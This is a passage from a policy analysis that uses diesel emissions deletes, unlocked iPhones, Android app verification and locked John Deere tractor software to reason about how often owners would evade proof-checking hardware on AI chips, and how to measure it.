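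Humble's reasoning may be too optimistic. The next president can resume prosecutions, but trucks deleted in the meantime will stay deleted unless somebody pays to refit them. The 2020 report assumes that such trucks can remain in service for up to 30 years. A few years of lenient enforcement could likewise leave a stock of uncertified chips.

### Warnings in place of derates

In July 2026, the EPA proposed replacing derates on new diesel vehicles and equipment with warnings. According to the law firm Van Ness Feldman, the warnings would be a continuous visible signal and scheduled 90-second audible signals, and manufacturers could keep the current system through model year 2028. A similar change followed the repeal of the seat belt interlock.

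EPA says in its fact sheet *Proposed Rule* (2026) that it is responding to diesel operators who have had sudden losses of speed and shutdowns. It is also considering guidance that would let manufacturers remove derates from vehicles already in use.

There is good evidence that some of the equipment was unreliable. School Transportation News reports that Cummins recalled truck and bus engines from 2010 to 2015 because their catalysts wore out faster than expected. In February 2026, the agency demanded failure data from 14 manufacturers. The next month, based on preliminary findings, it told makers they could prevent false alarms by replacing fluid-quality sensors with NOx sensors. Those false alarms penalized owners who had complied with the rule, as faulty seat belt interlocks had.

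The California Air Resources Board (2026), the state's air pollution regulator, replies that anecdotes from operators are no substitute for an unbiased survey. It adds that a 2023 rule had already relaxed the derates considerably. It warns that without any derate, operators could fill the diesel exhaust fluid tank with water, and tailpipe NOx could rise about a hundredfold. The Environmental Protection Network argues in *EPN Comments on Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) that compliance would become effectively voluntary.

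The agency's draft analysis doesn't estimate how much ending derates would increase NOx emissions. The Environmental Defense Fund, NRDC and others estimated the increase using scenarios in which a fixed share of heavy road vehicles stops using diesel exhaust fluid. Most of their estimates cover 2027 to 2055, and the ranges reflect different assumptions about how much an untreated engine emits.

| Share of vehicles without fluid | Extra NOx (million tons) | Increase over expected total | Premature deaths |
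|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4 to 4.3 | 21% to 38% | 16,200 to 37,300 |
| 20% | 23.8 to 42.0 | 211% to 372% | 156,000 to 347,000 |

The harm grows almost in proportion to the assumed share, so the estimate depends mainly on whether 2% or 20% is closer to the truth. The groups offer these shares as possibilities, not forecasts. Nobody has measured how many operators would let the tank run dry if the truck kept going. The pickup records can't be used to estimate that number, because those owners paid for a permanent change, while leaving the tank empty costs nothing and is easy to reverse.

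Ending derates could therefore reduce sales of delete kits but increase pollution. Suppose 100 trucks in every 1,000 have delete kits, half of them because the owners feared derates. If derates end, sales of kits might fall by half. But if another 100 owners then stop buying fluid, 150 trucks would run without NOx control, up from 100.

Warnings would still help drivers who forget to refill the fluid, as they helped drivers who forgot their seat belts, but a driver who skips the fluid to save money already knows the tank is empty.

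### Shorter warranties and later repair bills

The same proposal would keep emissions warranties at their current length and cancel the longer ones due to start in 2027. EPA expects this to save up to $6,000 on a new truck. The California Air Resources Board objects that owners would pay for the repairs instead.

For a heavy long-haul truck, the draft analysis supports the objection. Cancelling the longer warranty would reduce the maker's cost by $3,404, which competition might lead it to pass on to the buyer. The owner's repair bills would rise by $7,297 over the truck's life, and spending on fluid would fall by $983. If the maker passed on the full saving, the owner would end up about $2,900 worse off. Owners of light short-haul trucks would come out about $5,000 ahead, because their warranty saving is larger and they drive less.

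Owners have more reason to delete emissions controls when the cost of those controls comes in later repairs instead of the purchase price, even if the total is the same. A delete kit lets them avoid future repair bills, but it can't recover money they have already spent on a long warranty. Makers of proof-checking hardware could therefore include maintenance and certificates in the purchase price.

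EPA's emissions model holds a truck's emissions constant until the warranty ends and then raises them. EPA assumes that owners begin to tamper with the controls or neglect them at that point, which the model doesn't test. On this assumption, shorter warranties account for almost all of the 36,673 extra tons of NOx that the agency expects in 2055, an 11.6% increase in emissions from heavy vehicles.

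The proposal has not yet become a final rule. The agency held hearings in late July and took comments until the end of August. The Truck and Engine Manufacturers Association wanted a final rule by the end of the year, according to CCJ's *EPA proposes to end DEF derates for good, scale back warranty requirements*. Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026) reported that fleets were still waiting for it in mid-November. On November 24, FleetOwner's *EPA 2027 updates* (2026) described makers preparing their 2027 engines under rules that were still not final.

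### Finding out whether deletions rise

Economic theory predicts more deletions now that sellers no longer face prison, because kits should become cheaper and easier to find. Enforcement records are a poor way to check this, since nearly all the evidence in the 2020 report came from investigations. If the number of cases falls after 2026, the cause could be fewer deletions or less investigation.

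Random inspections would be much better evidence than sales and enforcement records. Inspectors would have to look at the hardware or test the exhaust, since the truck's own diagnostics can't be trusted. If about 10% of trucks have deleted controls today, inspectors would need to examine roughly 1,800 trucks now and another 1,800 later to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 13%. The agency's surveys in the 1980s covered more cars than that.

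Roadside sensors that measure the exhaust of passing trucks could cover many more vehicles without stopping anyone. A deleted truck emits so much NOx that it should stand out. A broken catalyst or an empty fluid tank could produce similar readings, so inspectors would still need to stop a sample of the dirtiest trucks to learn the cause.

Sales of diesel exhaust fluid are a cheaper indicator of how many trucks have delete kits. Trucks with selective catalytic reduction use fluid roughly in proportion to the diesel they burn. If trucks burning a tenth of this diesel stopped using fluid, its sales would fall by about a tenth relative to diesel sales. Analysts would have to allow for newer engines that need a different dose. The measure would also include trucks running with an empty fluid tank, which makes it more useful for estimating pollution than demand for kits.

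The switch from derates to warnings could provide the best evidence on motives. If some makers switch in 2027 and others keep derates through 2028, trucks of the same age will differ mainly in what happens when the diesel exhaust fluid runs out. A higher deletion rate among the trucks with derates would suggest that owners were buying kits to avoid losing power. If the rates were the same, repair bills or the wish for a faster truck would be more likely motives.

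## Counts of missing devices: carrier-unlocked and region-unlocked phones

In January 2008, a financial analyst estimated that people were using about a million iPhones, more than a quarter of those Apple had sold, on networks Apple had not approved. The analyst compared Apple's sales with the number of phones that approved carriers had activated and tried to explain the difference, but did not inspect any phones or survey their owners.

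Investigators can count purchases of diesel delete kits from sellers' invoices, but only if they find the sellers. A count of missing devices needs no cooperation from anyone who evades a restriction. However, it shows only that devices aren't where the maker expected them, and the reasons can have little to do with the restriction.

### Why sellers lock phones

A carrier lock is software that stops a phone from working on other companies' networks, even compatible ones. Unlocking a phone means disabling that software. A region lock restricts a phone to part of the world, for example by making it reject SIM cards (the chips that identify customers to a network) from other regions.

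Carriers often sell phones below cost and recover the money through monthly bills. Suppose a carrier sells a $400 phone for $100 and earns $20 a month from the service. It needs 15 months to recover the $300 subsidy, so it loses money if the customer takes the phone to a competitor after two months. Locks protect the subsidy, and they also protect exclusive deals, such as the one that made AT&T the only American carrier for the first iPhone.

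Region locks help phone makers charge different prices in different countries. If a maker charges $600 for a phone in one country and $400 in another, a trader can buy it in the cheaper country and resell it in the other for less than $600. A region lock makes the imported phone less useful.

Proof-checking hardware would probably cost its owner extra, whereas a locked phone is often cheaper than an unlocked one. Verizon makes this point in the US Federal Communications Commission order *Service Rules for the 698-746, 747-762 and 777-792 MHz Bands* (2026). Verizon says anyone can buy an unlocked phone on the first day by giving up the subsidy. A customer who takes a $300 discount and leaves the lock alone presumably values the freedom to switch carriers at less than $300.

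But the discount also attracts people who plan to remove the lock and keep the savings. A government that subsidized certified chips could have the same problem if owners could disable the proof checker, because the subsidy would help pay for chips bought by people who planned to disable it.

For about 18 months, Americans who unlocked a new phone without the carrier's permission risked breaking copyright law. The Librarian of Congress, who can grant exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks, decided in October 2012 to end the exemption for phones bought after January 2013. More than 100,000 people signed a petition against the change. In December 2013, at the urging of the FCC's chairman, several large carriers voluntarily agreed to unlock contract phones once customers had paid for them, and prepaid phones within a year of activation. Congress restored the exemption in August 2014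 but didn't require carriers to unlock phones.

### A million missing iPhones

*Apple's $300 million gray market dilemma* (Philip Elmer-DeWitt, 2008) reports that Apple had sold 3.75 million iPhones by December 29, 2007. AT&T had activated just under 2 million by the end of the year. Toni Sacconaghi, an analyst at Bernstein Research, tried to account for the others. The Register's *Apple on the lookout for one million unlocked iPhones* gives the rest of the calculation.

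| Step | iPhones |
|---|---|
| Sold by Apple | 3,750,000 |
| Minus phones activated by AT&T | Just under 2,000,000 |
| Minus phones sold in Europe | 315,000 |
| Unaccounted for | About 1,450,000 |
| Minus unsold stock | 480,000 |
| Presumed unlocked | About 970,000 |

That is 26% of sales. The published figure of 27% comes from rounding 970,000 to a million before dividing.

The estimate of unsold stock is the least reliable number. Sacconaghi thought most of the missing phones were in warehouses, but changed his mind after talking to Apple's distributors and other sources. Each additional phone counted as stock lowers the estimate of unlocked phones by one. That estimate falls to 750,000, or 20% of sales, if stock was 700,000, and rises to 1.15 million, or 31%, if stock was 300,000.

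The calculation also misses phones that owners activated with AT&T and unlocked later, and it assumes that nobody unlocked a phone sold in Europe. Both make the estimate too low. But it also counts a phone as unlocked if the buyer had lost it, broken it or not yet taken it out of the box.

### Why the estimates differed

Apple had given a much lower estimate a few months earlier. In October 2007, its chief operating officer, Tim Cook, told analysts that buyers had probably intended to unlock 250,000 of the first 1.4 million iPhones. Fortune's *Apple* suggests that the company may have reached this figure simply by subtracting AT&T's activations from its sales. Cook added that many of these purchases came after a $200 price cut, so some people apparently wanted an iPhone they could unlock, but not at the original price.

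A group of programmers who wrote unlocking software had counted half a million downloads of it by then. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of unlocked phones because one owner might download the software several times and a shop could use a single copy on hundreds of phones.

The highest estimate came from Shaw Wu of American Technology Research, who had dismissed the number of unlocked iPhones as "immaterial" in October. By February 2008, he thought there were at least a million and perhaps 1.5 million, according to *As many as 1.5 million iPhones were hacked* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2008).

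| Estimate | Date | Unlocked iPhones | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | October 2007 | 250,000 | 18% of 1.4 million sold |
| Sacconaghi | January 2008 | About 1 million | 27% of 3.75 million sold |
| Wu | February 2008 | 1 million to 1.5 million | 25% to 38% of 4 million shipped |

Much of the spread is due to timing. Cook's figure covers sales up to the end of September, and Apple sold another 2.35 million phones by the end of December. If Cook and Sacconaghi were both right, people unlocked about 720,000 of those, or 31%. The estimates also measure different things, since Cook was guessing at buyers' intentions and Sacconaghi was counting phones missing from the records. Wu relied on unnamed sources. None of them had a direct count, but an estimate that roughly a fifth to a third of the phones had been unlocked by the end of 2007 seems reasonable.

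### Countries where Apple didn't sell the phone

That share greatly overstates how many owners rejected the lock itself. According to The Register, most of the unlocked phones were in places where Apple didn't officially sell the iPhone. Wu's sources said people were using the iPhone in 35 to 40 countries, although Apple had authorized sales in only four. Most of the phones came from the United States, where the exchange rate made them relatively cheap for foreigners.

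In the other countries, no local carrier was approved, so buyers had to get an unlocked iPhone or go without. Even if Apple had sold every phone without a lock, traders would still have exported many of them. The lock made this trade harder, but the lack of an official supply created much of the demand.

The first iPhone's carrier lock therefore also worked as a region lock. It kept the phone off foreign networks and protected the terms Apple hoped to get from carriers abroad. Sacconaghi thought a Chinese carrier, for example, would have little reason to pay for exclusive rights if unlocked iPhones were already coming into China.

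A mandate for proof-checking hardware could create the same kind of demand if governments also restricted exports of certified chips. A laboratory in an excluded country might willingly accept the proof check but would have to buy its chips on the gray market, where genuine goods are sold outside approved channels. It would have no reason to use the gray market if it were allowed to buy certified chips. Better specifications or lower prices would not help while it was barred from buying them.

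If lack of supply was the main cause, unlocking should have fallen wherever official sales began. Fortune presumed that the market had shrunk after Apple announced sales in England, Germany and France, and after a software update disabled some unlocked phones. Sacconaghi's later estimate suggests that it grew. But the worldwide totals can't show whether unlocking fell in those three countries while rising elsewhere. A proper test would compare the number of unlocked iPhones on one country's networks before and after the official launch.

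The software updates were not much of a deterrent. They usually locked the phones again, but programmers had defeated a new version in less than a week.

Apple also had reasons both to stop unlocking and to tolerate it. It received $300 to $400 from the carrier for each iPhone on an approved network, so Sacconaghi calculated that an unlocked phone brought in half as much revenue and up to 75% less profit. He estimated that each million unlocked phones cost Apple $300 million to $500 million. This estimate assumes the buyers would otherwise have signed up with an approved carrier. Someone in a country without one would probably have bought nothing, in which case Apple made money from the sale. Apple also wanted to sell 10 million iPhones in 2008, and unlocked phones counted toward that target.

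Chip makers could face a similar conflict of interest under a mandate. A maker gets paid for a certified chip even if the owner later disables the proof checker, so a regulator shouldn't rely on the maker alone to detect disabled checkers.

### Verizon's 60-day rule

Verizon had to unlock its phones much sooner than its main competitors did. In 2007, the FCC banned phone locking on certain radio frequencies, which Verizon later bought. The FCC relaxed the ban in 2019 so that Verizon could lock phones for 60 days to protect against fraud. After the 60 days, Verizon had to unlock them automatically, even if the customer still owed money, unless it had already identified the purchase as fraudulent.

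In 2021, Verizon bought TracFone, which had about 20 million prepaid customers. TracFone had kept its phones locked for a year, but after the purchase it had to unlock them after 60 days, like Verizon. Verizon later asked the FCC to lift the requirement, and the agency agreed on January 12, 2026. The waiver lasts until the FCC decides on a rule for the whole industry. In the meantime, Verizon has promised to follow the voluntary standards from 2013.

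Verizon estimated that it lost 784,703 devices to fraud in 2023, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It also reported that fraud rose by about 55% after TracFone shortened its lock period. In one scheme around New York City, customers activated 18,000 discounted iPhones on $30 plans, paid for one month and never used the service. Resellers later advertised the phones. Because the service cost only $30 per phone, the buyers could profit from even a modest discount.

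These figures come from a company that wanted the rule lifted. The 55% also seems to cover more than fraud. The FCC cites a report that Verizon submitted, in which the consulting firm Brattle found a 55.4% rise in 2023 in iPhones that customers deactivated after no more than two payments.

The Rural Wireless Association, which represents small carriers, argued that customers might have left for innocent reasons, such as moving to another area. The FCC replied that the association hadn't explained why those reasons would become more common after the merger. That is a fair reply about people moving, but a shorter lock gives honest customers a new reason to leave early. They can buy a subsidized phone, wait 60 days and take it to a cheaper carrier. The carrier loses its subsidy whether the customer is honest or a trafficker, and Brattle's count doesn't distinguish between the two.

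Public Knowledge, a consumer group, pointed out that AT&T and T-Mobile also report high rates of fraud and trafficking, although their locks last much longer. The FCC answered that both companies consider 60 days too short. Long locks don't eliminate fraud, but they might reduce it. To find out, the FCC would need each carrier's fraud losses as a share of the phones it sold, and the order doesn't give those figures.

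Opponents also said that Britain and Canada had banned locked phones without a meaningful rise in fraud. The FCC rejected this argument because it was considering only Verizon's request, not rules for all carriers. That may be a sound legal reason, but it meant the FCC did not examine some of the most useful evidence.

The waiver could provide better evidence. If longer locks deter fraud, Verizon's losses should fall compared with those of AT&T and T-Mobile. The comparison will work only if the other carriers' policies stay about the same, and the market is already changing. Saleem reported in *Apple Will Now Carrier-Lock iPhones That You Purchase From T-Mobile Or Verizon* (July 2026) that iPhones bought from Apple on T-Mobile or Verizon installment plans would come locked until the customer had paid in full.

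The FCC may also replace the waiver with a common rule, and some Republican senators support that effort, according to Law360's *GOP Sens. Back FCC Cellphone 'Unlocking' Rules*. Keith (2026) reports in *EchoStar, Consumer Groups Urge FCC to Require Phone Unlocking After 180 Days* that the satellite and wireless company EchoStar and five other groups asked the FCC on November 30 to require automatic unlocking after 180 days. They told the agency that inconsistent policies prevent customers from switching providers.

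### Owners, traffickers and thieves

Verizon's figure of 784,703 lost devices doesn't measure how many owners wanted to escape a lock, because traffickers and thieves also want unlocked phones. An owner might want to change carriers or use a local SIM card on vacation. A trafficker wants to buy a phone at a subsidized price and resell it at full price, and a thief wants a phone that is easy to sell. Verizon blamed the 60-day rule for making its shops a target and reported more than 46 robberies in the Washington area in 12 months.

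Phone thieves and traffickers depend on an eventual buyer, but someone in Cuba who pays for a stolen iPhone wants a working phone and may know nothing about its history. Much of this trade also didn't require tampering, because Verizon had to unlock the phones on a fixed schedule.

The same distinction would matter in a count of missing AI chips. A mandate could make chips built before it more valuable than certified ones, and thieves might steal them from data centers that were using them legally. Each theft would leave an unchecked chip with an unknown holder, even though the original owner didn't want to evade the mandate. Better locks on the data center could prevent these thefts, but they wouldn't stop an owner from secretly selling chips and reporting them stolen.

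### What the price of an unlocked phone can show

Verizon told the FCC that its trafficked phones sell on the dark web for a premium of "up to $300 or more". Taken literally, that phrase could describe any premium. The FCC's order also doesn't include the price Verizon used for comparison. If it was the discounted price in an American shop, the premium includes the carrier's subsidy and is a poor measure of the value of unlocking.

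A useful comparison would use the prices of locked and unlocked phones of the same model and condition, on sale in the same country at the same time. Even then, the price difference could greatly understate how much owners value an unlocked phone. If a repair shop will unlock any phone for $40, hardly anyone will pay $100 more for one that is already unlocked. The premium can't rise far above the unlocking fee plus what buyers would pay to avoid the trouble and the risk of damage.

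A small premium for uncertified chips could therefore mean that few owners minded the proof check, or that it was cheap to disable. If tampering were nearly impossible, the premium could rise until it matched the functionality penalty for the most restricted buyers.

The price difference between two countries shows what a trader could gain by moving region-locked phones from one to the other. A trader who removes region locks may care only about that profit, so a count of region-unlocked phones can't by itself show that their users found the lock a nuisance. To estimate what owners in one country would pay to use foreign SIM cards, compare the prices of region-locked and unrestricted phones within that country.

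### Certified and uncertified Android phones

Google is introducing a check that is closer to proof-checking hardware, because it applies to what a device may run. A certified Android phone comes with Google's apps and services, including the Play Store. On these phones, Google wants every app to come from a developer who has verified their identity and registered the app. The check confirms who is responsible for an app but doesn't prove the app is safe.

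The rule took effect on September 30, 2026 for participating app stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. According to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026), the rule will begin to apply worldwide in January 2027, starting with seven app distributors and expanding over several months to every source of apps, including websites.

Google says that registered apps already account for more than 99% of installations. The restriction could still affect more than 1% of owners, because each owner installs many apps. Suppose the average owner has installed 40 apps, and 1% of all installations are of unregistered apps. The rule then affects 40% of owners if each affected owner has one unregistered app, and 4% if each has ten. Some developers of unregistered apps may also register before the rule reaches them.

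Owners of certified phones can still install an unregistered app if they accept the risk and complete several extra steps, including a 24-hour wait (Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). This procedure is hard to reconcile with the claim by the campaign Keep Android Open that there will be "no opt-out". The campaign's complaint that developers must register with Google and hand over government ID is better founded, although Google lets students and hobbyists share an app with up to 50 devices without an ID check.

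The procedure lets an owner who wants one unregistered app wait a day instead of leaving the scheme by replacing the phone's operating system. The delay suits Google's stated purpose because it gives people time to recognize a scam. Fewer owners would also seek uncertified chips if certified ones had a similar option, but a determined terrorist could then run a dangerous program after waiting a day.

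Owners who want to avoid the check can legally use an uncertified phone. LineageOS, a free version of Android that owners can install themselves, doesn't include Google's services or go through Google's certification. Sharma (2026), in *There's one group of Android users Google's new sideloading rules won't affect*, reports that the project won't adopt the check. Owners can add Google's apps to LineageOS separately, and the project knows of no package of those apps that plans to include the check. An uncertified phone may thus lose less functionality than its lack of certification suggests.

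GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for privacy, is another alternative. It used to support only Google's Pixel phones, but in September 2026 the project confirmed that the Motorola Signature 27 would be next (Keverenge, *GrapheneOS just confirmed its first supported non-Pixel phone*, 2026). Supply may not expand easily, however. The project alleges that Google has been discouraging other phone makers from working with GrapheneOS (TechSpot, *GrapheneOS accuses Google of pressuring phone makers to stay away*, 2026).

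There is little sign so far of a move to uncertified phones. In *market volume update*, a GrapheneOS forum member replying to Eirikr70 gave a rough, undated estimate of 250,000 users. That would be only about one user for every 12,000 of the world's roughly three billion Android devices. Those users may also have chosen GrapheneOS for its privacy features, which attracted people before Google announced the check. Motorola's support makes an uncertified phone easier to get, but it doesn't show how many people want one.

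The staggered introduction allows a better test because, between October and December 2026, the check applied in Brazil, for example, but not in Argentina. If new installations of LineageOS and GrapheneOS rose faster in the first four countries than in similar countries nearby, the check would be a likely cause. The test may miss the owners who mind most, because the rule covered only participating stores during those months, and people who get their apps elsewhere had no reason to switch yet. Their response should start to appear in 2027, when the rule covers every source of apps.

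## Interviews, court files and resale prices: locked tractor software

When a farmer replaces an electronic part in a modern tractor, the new part may not work until a dealer's software authorizes it. Some American farmers have responded by buying cracked software, which is software altered to work without the maker's permission. Others have bought tractors too old to have the lock.

Farmers have told reporters, legislators and courts why they unlocked their tractors' software, but their accounts don't show how many others did so. By contrast, analysts who counted missing iPhones had to guess why people had unlocked them.

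Deere & Company, which makes John Deere equipment, chose to install the lock. No law requires it. A farmer who gets around it therefore has less to fear from the authorities than the owner of a diesel truck with disabled emissions controls, and may feel less guilty.

### What the lock withholds

*Deere in the Headlights* (O'Reilly, 2021), a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, explains that a new tractor computer comes without software, so someone has to program it before the tractor can run. Faults can also disable a tractor whose parts are all original. When a safety or emissions system detects a problem, or itself fails, the tractor may go into "limp mode", in which it can do little more than move slowly out of the way until someone fixes the fault and clears the error code. O'Reilly's group found as many as 125 sensors in one combine harvester.

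John Deere has said that less than 2% of repairs require reprogramming. Only about 25 of the more than 5,000 parts in its latest combine at the time needed it. At a 2% rate, a farm that makes 20 repairs a year has about a one-in-three chance of needing a dealer's software at least once.

The 2% also leaves out repairs in which the farmer needs the dealer only to find the fault or clear a code. Jared Wilson, a farmer O'Reilly interviewed, had a fertilizer spreader with a hydraulic problem in 2019. The cause was a blown mechanical valve, which needs no programming. Wilson believes he could have replaced it himself with the diagrams and diagnostic software. Instead, the spreader sat full of fertilizer at the dealership for 32 days.

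### Fees and lost days

In 2017, according to Boing Boing, farmers paid $230 plus $130 an hour for a technician to drive out and authorize a part they had installed themselves. Verdict says this was in addition to the cost of the repair. A one-hour visit therefore cost $360, which is a nuisance but small compared with the price of a tractor.

Waiting for the technician can cost far more. Wilson estimated that he lost two or three days of planting, worth $30,000 to $60,000. A slow dealership, rather than the software, caused some of the delay. But the lock left him few alternatives, because the next dealership was about 80 miles away and he would have had to shovel out the fertilizer before hauling the machine there.

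In the decision rule, the visit fee is part of the price penalty and the lost planting days are part of the functionality penalty. Whether a farmer loses planting days depends on luck. A farmer who loses $30,000 this way once in 20 years loses an average of $1,500 a year, about the cost of four one-hour visits. Many farmers would go 20 years without such a loss and might think the lock harmless.

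Proof-checking hardware could cause the same kind of irregular disruption. A chip that needs a certificate to run might work well for years, then stop on a day when a hospital needs it because the certificate server is down. Average running costs would be a poor measure of how much the hospital resented the failure.

### Inside the forums

Jason Koebler, a reporter for Vice's technology site Motherboard, went looking for cracked tractor software in 2017. His article *Why American Farmers Are Hacking Their Tractors With Ukrainian Firmware* describes paid, invite-only forums where farmers traded it. To join one, Koebler had to buy a $25 diagnostic part from another website, and the seller sent him a code for the forum instead of the part.

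Koebler found dozens of forum threads from farmers who wanted to repair or modify their tractors. People on the forums, and farmers who used cracked tractor software, said that programmers in countries such as Poland and Ukraine had produced much of it and sold it back to Americans.

This investigation is good evidence that the trade existed, but it doesn't show how large the trade was. A few dozen farmers could have written all those threads, or thousands could have bought software without posting anything. Vice reported that tractor hacking was becoming more popular, but gave no figures to check that against.

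The article also quotes Danny Kluthe, a Nebraska hog farmer who told state legislators that farmers can't wait for a dealership employee when a machine breaks down at a busy time. His testimony explains why someone might want cracked software, but it doesn't establish that he or anyone else who complained about the lock had bought any.

O'Reilly did find a farmer who had bought a pirated copy of Service Advisor, the program Deere's dealers use to diagnose and recalibrate machines. Kyle Schwarting, also from Nebraska, had a broken tractor and faced a bill of about $2,000 just to haul it to a dealer.

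*Farmers Are Having to Hack Their Own Tractors Just to Make Repairs* (Schrader, 2021) lists diagnostic programs and cables for sale, along with tools for changing a tractor's speed limit. Repairs such as fixing a broken valve don't require a higher speed limit, so the forums served at least two kinds of demand, one for repair and one for modification. The same farmer might have had both.

The legal risk to users was small. In 2015, US copyright officials allowed owners to break the digital locks on farm equipment for diagnosis, repair and lawful modification, provided they obeyed other laws, including emissions rules. Boing Boing points out that officials had no power to let anyone make the tools to break those locks. Schrader calls the trade a gray area. INCIBE's *American farmers install Ukrainian firmware on their tractors* (2017) warns that users could still lose the maker's warranty.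 They also had to trust software from an anonymous seller.

### What a survey would have to ask

O'Reilly's group campaigns for repair laws, so it had reason to choose farmers with striking stories. Even if every story is accurate, a few cases can't show how often farmers lose planting days or how many use unofficial tools.

A better study would choose farmers at random from a list of equipment owners and ask how many days each had lost waiting for a dealer, so that farmers with no trouble counted too. Some users of cracked software would deny using it if asked directly. To protect them, the study could have each farmer secretly toss a coin, say yes if it lands heads and answer truthfully if it lands tails, so that a yes doesn't reveal whether that farmer used the software. If 54% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from farmers who tossed heads and the other four from the half who answered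 truthfully, which implies that about 8% of farmers have used the software.

The coin flip makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 farmers, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 2% to 14%, so the survey would need several thousand. Researchers could use the same method to ask laboratories about uncertified chips.

### Old tractors at auction

A tractor that predates software locks is a lawful uncertified device. Its owner can repair it with ordinary tools and doesn't need an anonymous seller.

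Old tractors have sold for high prices. O'Reilly reports that a 1980 John Deere 4440 sold for $43,500 in Minnesota in April 2019. A 1989 John Deere sold for $71,000 that same year, according to Machinery Pete, a marketplace that tracks auctions. In 1989, the highest price for a John Deere that was about 30 years old was just over $7,200 in 2019 dollars.

This tenfold rise is poor evidence of what farmers will pay to avoid software. A tractor built in 1989 is much larger and more powerful than one built around 1959, so it should sell for more at the same age. These are also the highest prices, each of which may reflect an unusually well-kept machine or two determined bidders.

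O'Reilly puts the price of a new tractor at $150,000 to $250,000, so the $71,000 tractor cost between 28% and 47% as much as a new one. These high prices would also raise the value of old tractors, even without software locks, just as stricter rules for new cars raise the price of used cars.

Kris Folland, a Minnesota farmer, told a reporter that he bought older equipment mainly to make money. He added satellite steering to a 1979 John Deere (Cook, 2020, *technology a la carte*). He evidently wanted a machine that was cheap to own and that he could repair, and didn't object to electronics.

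Andrew McHargue's case is better evidence that lost function matters. McHargue, also from Nebraska, paid $300,000 for a new tractor in 2014. Error codes from its emissions system put it into limp mode during planting and kept it out of use for a week. Over several years he paid the dealership $8,000 to clear such codes. He then spent $160,000 on an older tractor without these problems.

The $8,000 in fees can't by itself explain why McHargue spent $160,000. The high price of new tractors can't explain the purchase either, because he already owned the newer machine. He may have expected to recover much of the money by selling the 2014 tractor, but he had still not managed to sell it by March 2020. He said he wanted to be able to fix the emissions system, not remove it.

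A researcher could estimate how much of the auction premium reflects repairability by comparing tractors of similar power and condition built just before and just after manufacturers introduced the software locks. The comparison would be imperfect if the later tractors also had more emissions equipment, since buyers may dislike that equipment for reasons unrelated to the locks.

Comparing resale prices before and after Deere changes its repair policy can help isolate how much buyers value repairability. Suppose a tractor without the software lock sells for $15,000 more than a similar locked one, and Deere then gives owners the software they need for repairs. If the gap falls to $5,000, repairability probably accounted for about $10,000 of it. Farm incomes and interest rates also affect prices, but they should affect both tractors about equally.

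### A new tractor without a computer

The supply of old tractors can't grow, but a Canadian company, Ursa Ag, has begun making new tractors without the electronics, including the computer. AgNavigator's *No tech, no problem* (2026) gives the example of a computerized tractor that is mechanically sound but won't start because a faulty sensor has sent an error code.

404 Media's *Demand Is Booming for New No Tech, Repairable Tractor* reports that more than a thousand farmers from about 30 countries contacted Ursa Ag after a farm show. The company had built just under 100 tractors and was trying to triple its production capacity. Ursa Ag's Doug Wilson said farmers tell him every day about buying 1987 machinery to avoid having a computer.

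Farmers can inquire without committing to buy, so the thousand contacts don't show how many would buy. Ursa Ag's tractors also cost about half as much as a Deere, so a farmer might choose one only for the price. If Ursa Ag charged as much as Deere for a tractor of the same power and still sold out, that would be much stronger evidence that farmers want to avoid software.

Wilson accepts that advanced tractors are worth their price for some jobs, but thinks farms need that technology for only 5% of their work. For the rest, an owner gives up little by choosing the simpler machine.

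### Deere's case and its critics

Deere argues that owners could already do most repairs themselves, and that dealers are needed for the rest to keep machines within emissions and safety standards. It sold manuals and a diagnostic tool, Customer Service ADVISOR, which John Deere's *Self-Repair Made Easy* describes as available to customers and independent shops.

Trade groups for equipment makers and dealers argued that wider access would let repair shops bypass emissions limits and would expose the makers' source code, the readable instructions from which they build their software. O'Reilly replied that bypassing the limits would remain illegal. That is true but not very reassuring, because many owners of diesel pickups bypassed them anyway. O'Reilly's stronger point is that right-to-repair bills would require makers to provide only the finished software, which a farmer can load into a replacement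 part without being able to read or rewrite it. However, cracked copies of Deere's programs were on sale, so someone had evidently altered them without being given the source code.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, and five states accused Deere of monopolizing repairs. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* alleges that Deere restricted farmers and independent mechanics for decades. Owners had an incomplete version of the software, and only dealers had the full one. A farmer who needed a dealer for one restricted step might let the dealer do the rest, so the lock could bring in work that it didn't directly restrict. O'Reilly reports that service and repair had been three to six times as profitable for Deere and its dealers as selling new equipment.

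Raza (2026) reports in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* that Deere called the lawsuit baseless and argued that it could not monopolize repair services because it doesn't provide them directly. Federal judge Iain Johnston refused to end the case early, according to OPE+'s *U.S. District Judge rejects Deere’s motion to end FTC lawsuit on right-to-repair* (2025). His ruling didn't decide whether the allegations were true, and the two sides settled before trial.

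### The two settlements of 2026

In April 2026, Deere agreed to pay $99 million to settle a separate class action by farmers who had paid its dealers for repairs to large equipment since January 2018. It also promised to provide repair tools for ten years. Deere admitted no wrongdoing.

Tsai (2026), in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, quotes a report that farmers would recover 26% to 53% of what they had been overcharged. If those percentages refer to the whole fund, the total overcharge was about $190 million to $380 million, or very roughly $110 to $240 a year for each of some 200,000 farmers over eight years. The average farmer therefore had little financial reason to seek cracked software, although these estimates leave out lost crops and time.

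404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* reports critics' objections to the settlement. After legal fees, about $79 million would remain, or roughly $395 a farmer. Farmers covered by the settlement could not sue Deere over repairs again, and Deere would have to offer tools on "fair and reasonable" terms, which the settlement hardly defined. Wilson Farms, one of the plaintiffs, filed a 53-page objection to the settlement.

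The FTC and the states filed their settlement on July 8. It pays farmers nothing but gives them better access to tools. The FTC lists what owners and independent mechanics would be able to do:

- read and clear fault codes
- reprogram electronic parts and pair new ones with the machine
- restart a machine after an emissions-related shutdown
- search the manuals and troubleshooting advice that dealers use

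*Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), filed in court, allows the restart in connection with a repair, which is different from permission to remove the emissions system. Deere would also have to share future tools once more than half its US dealer locations had them. Dealers could not retaliate against owners who did their own repairs.

| | Class settlement | FTC settlement |
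|---|---|---|
| Money for farmers | $99 million before fees | None |
| Length of Deere's obligations | 10 years | 10 years |
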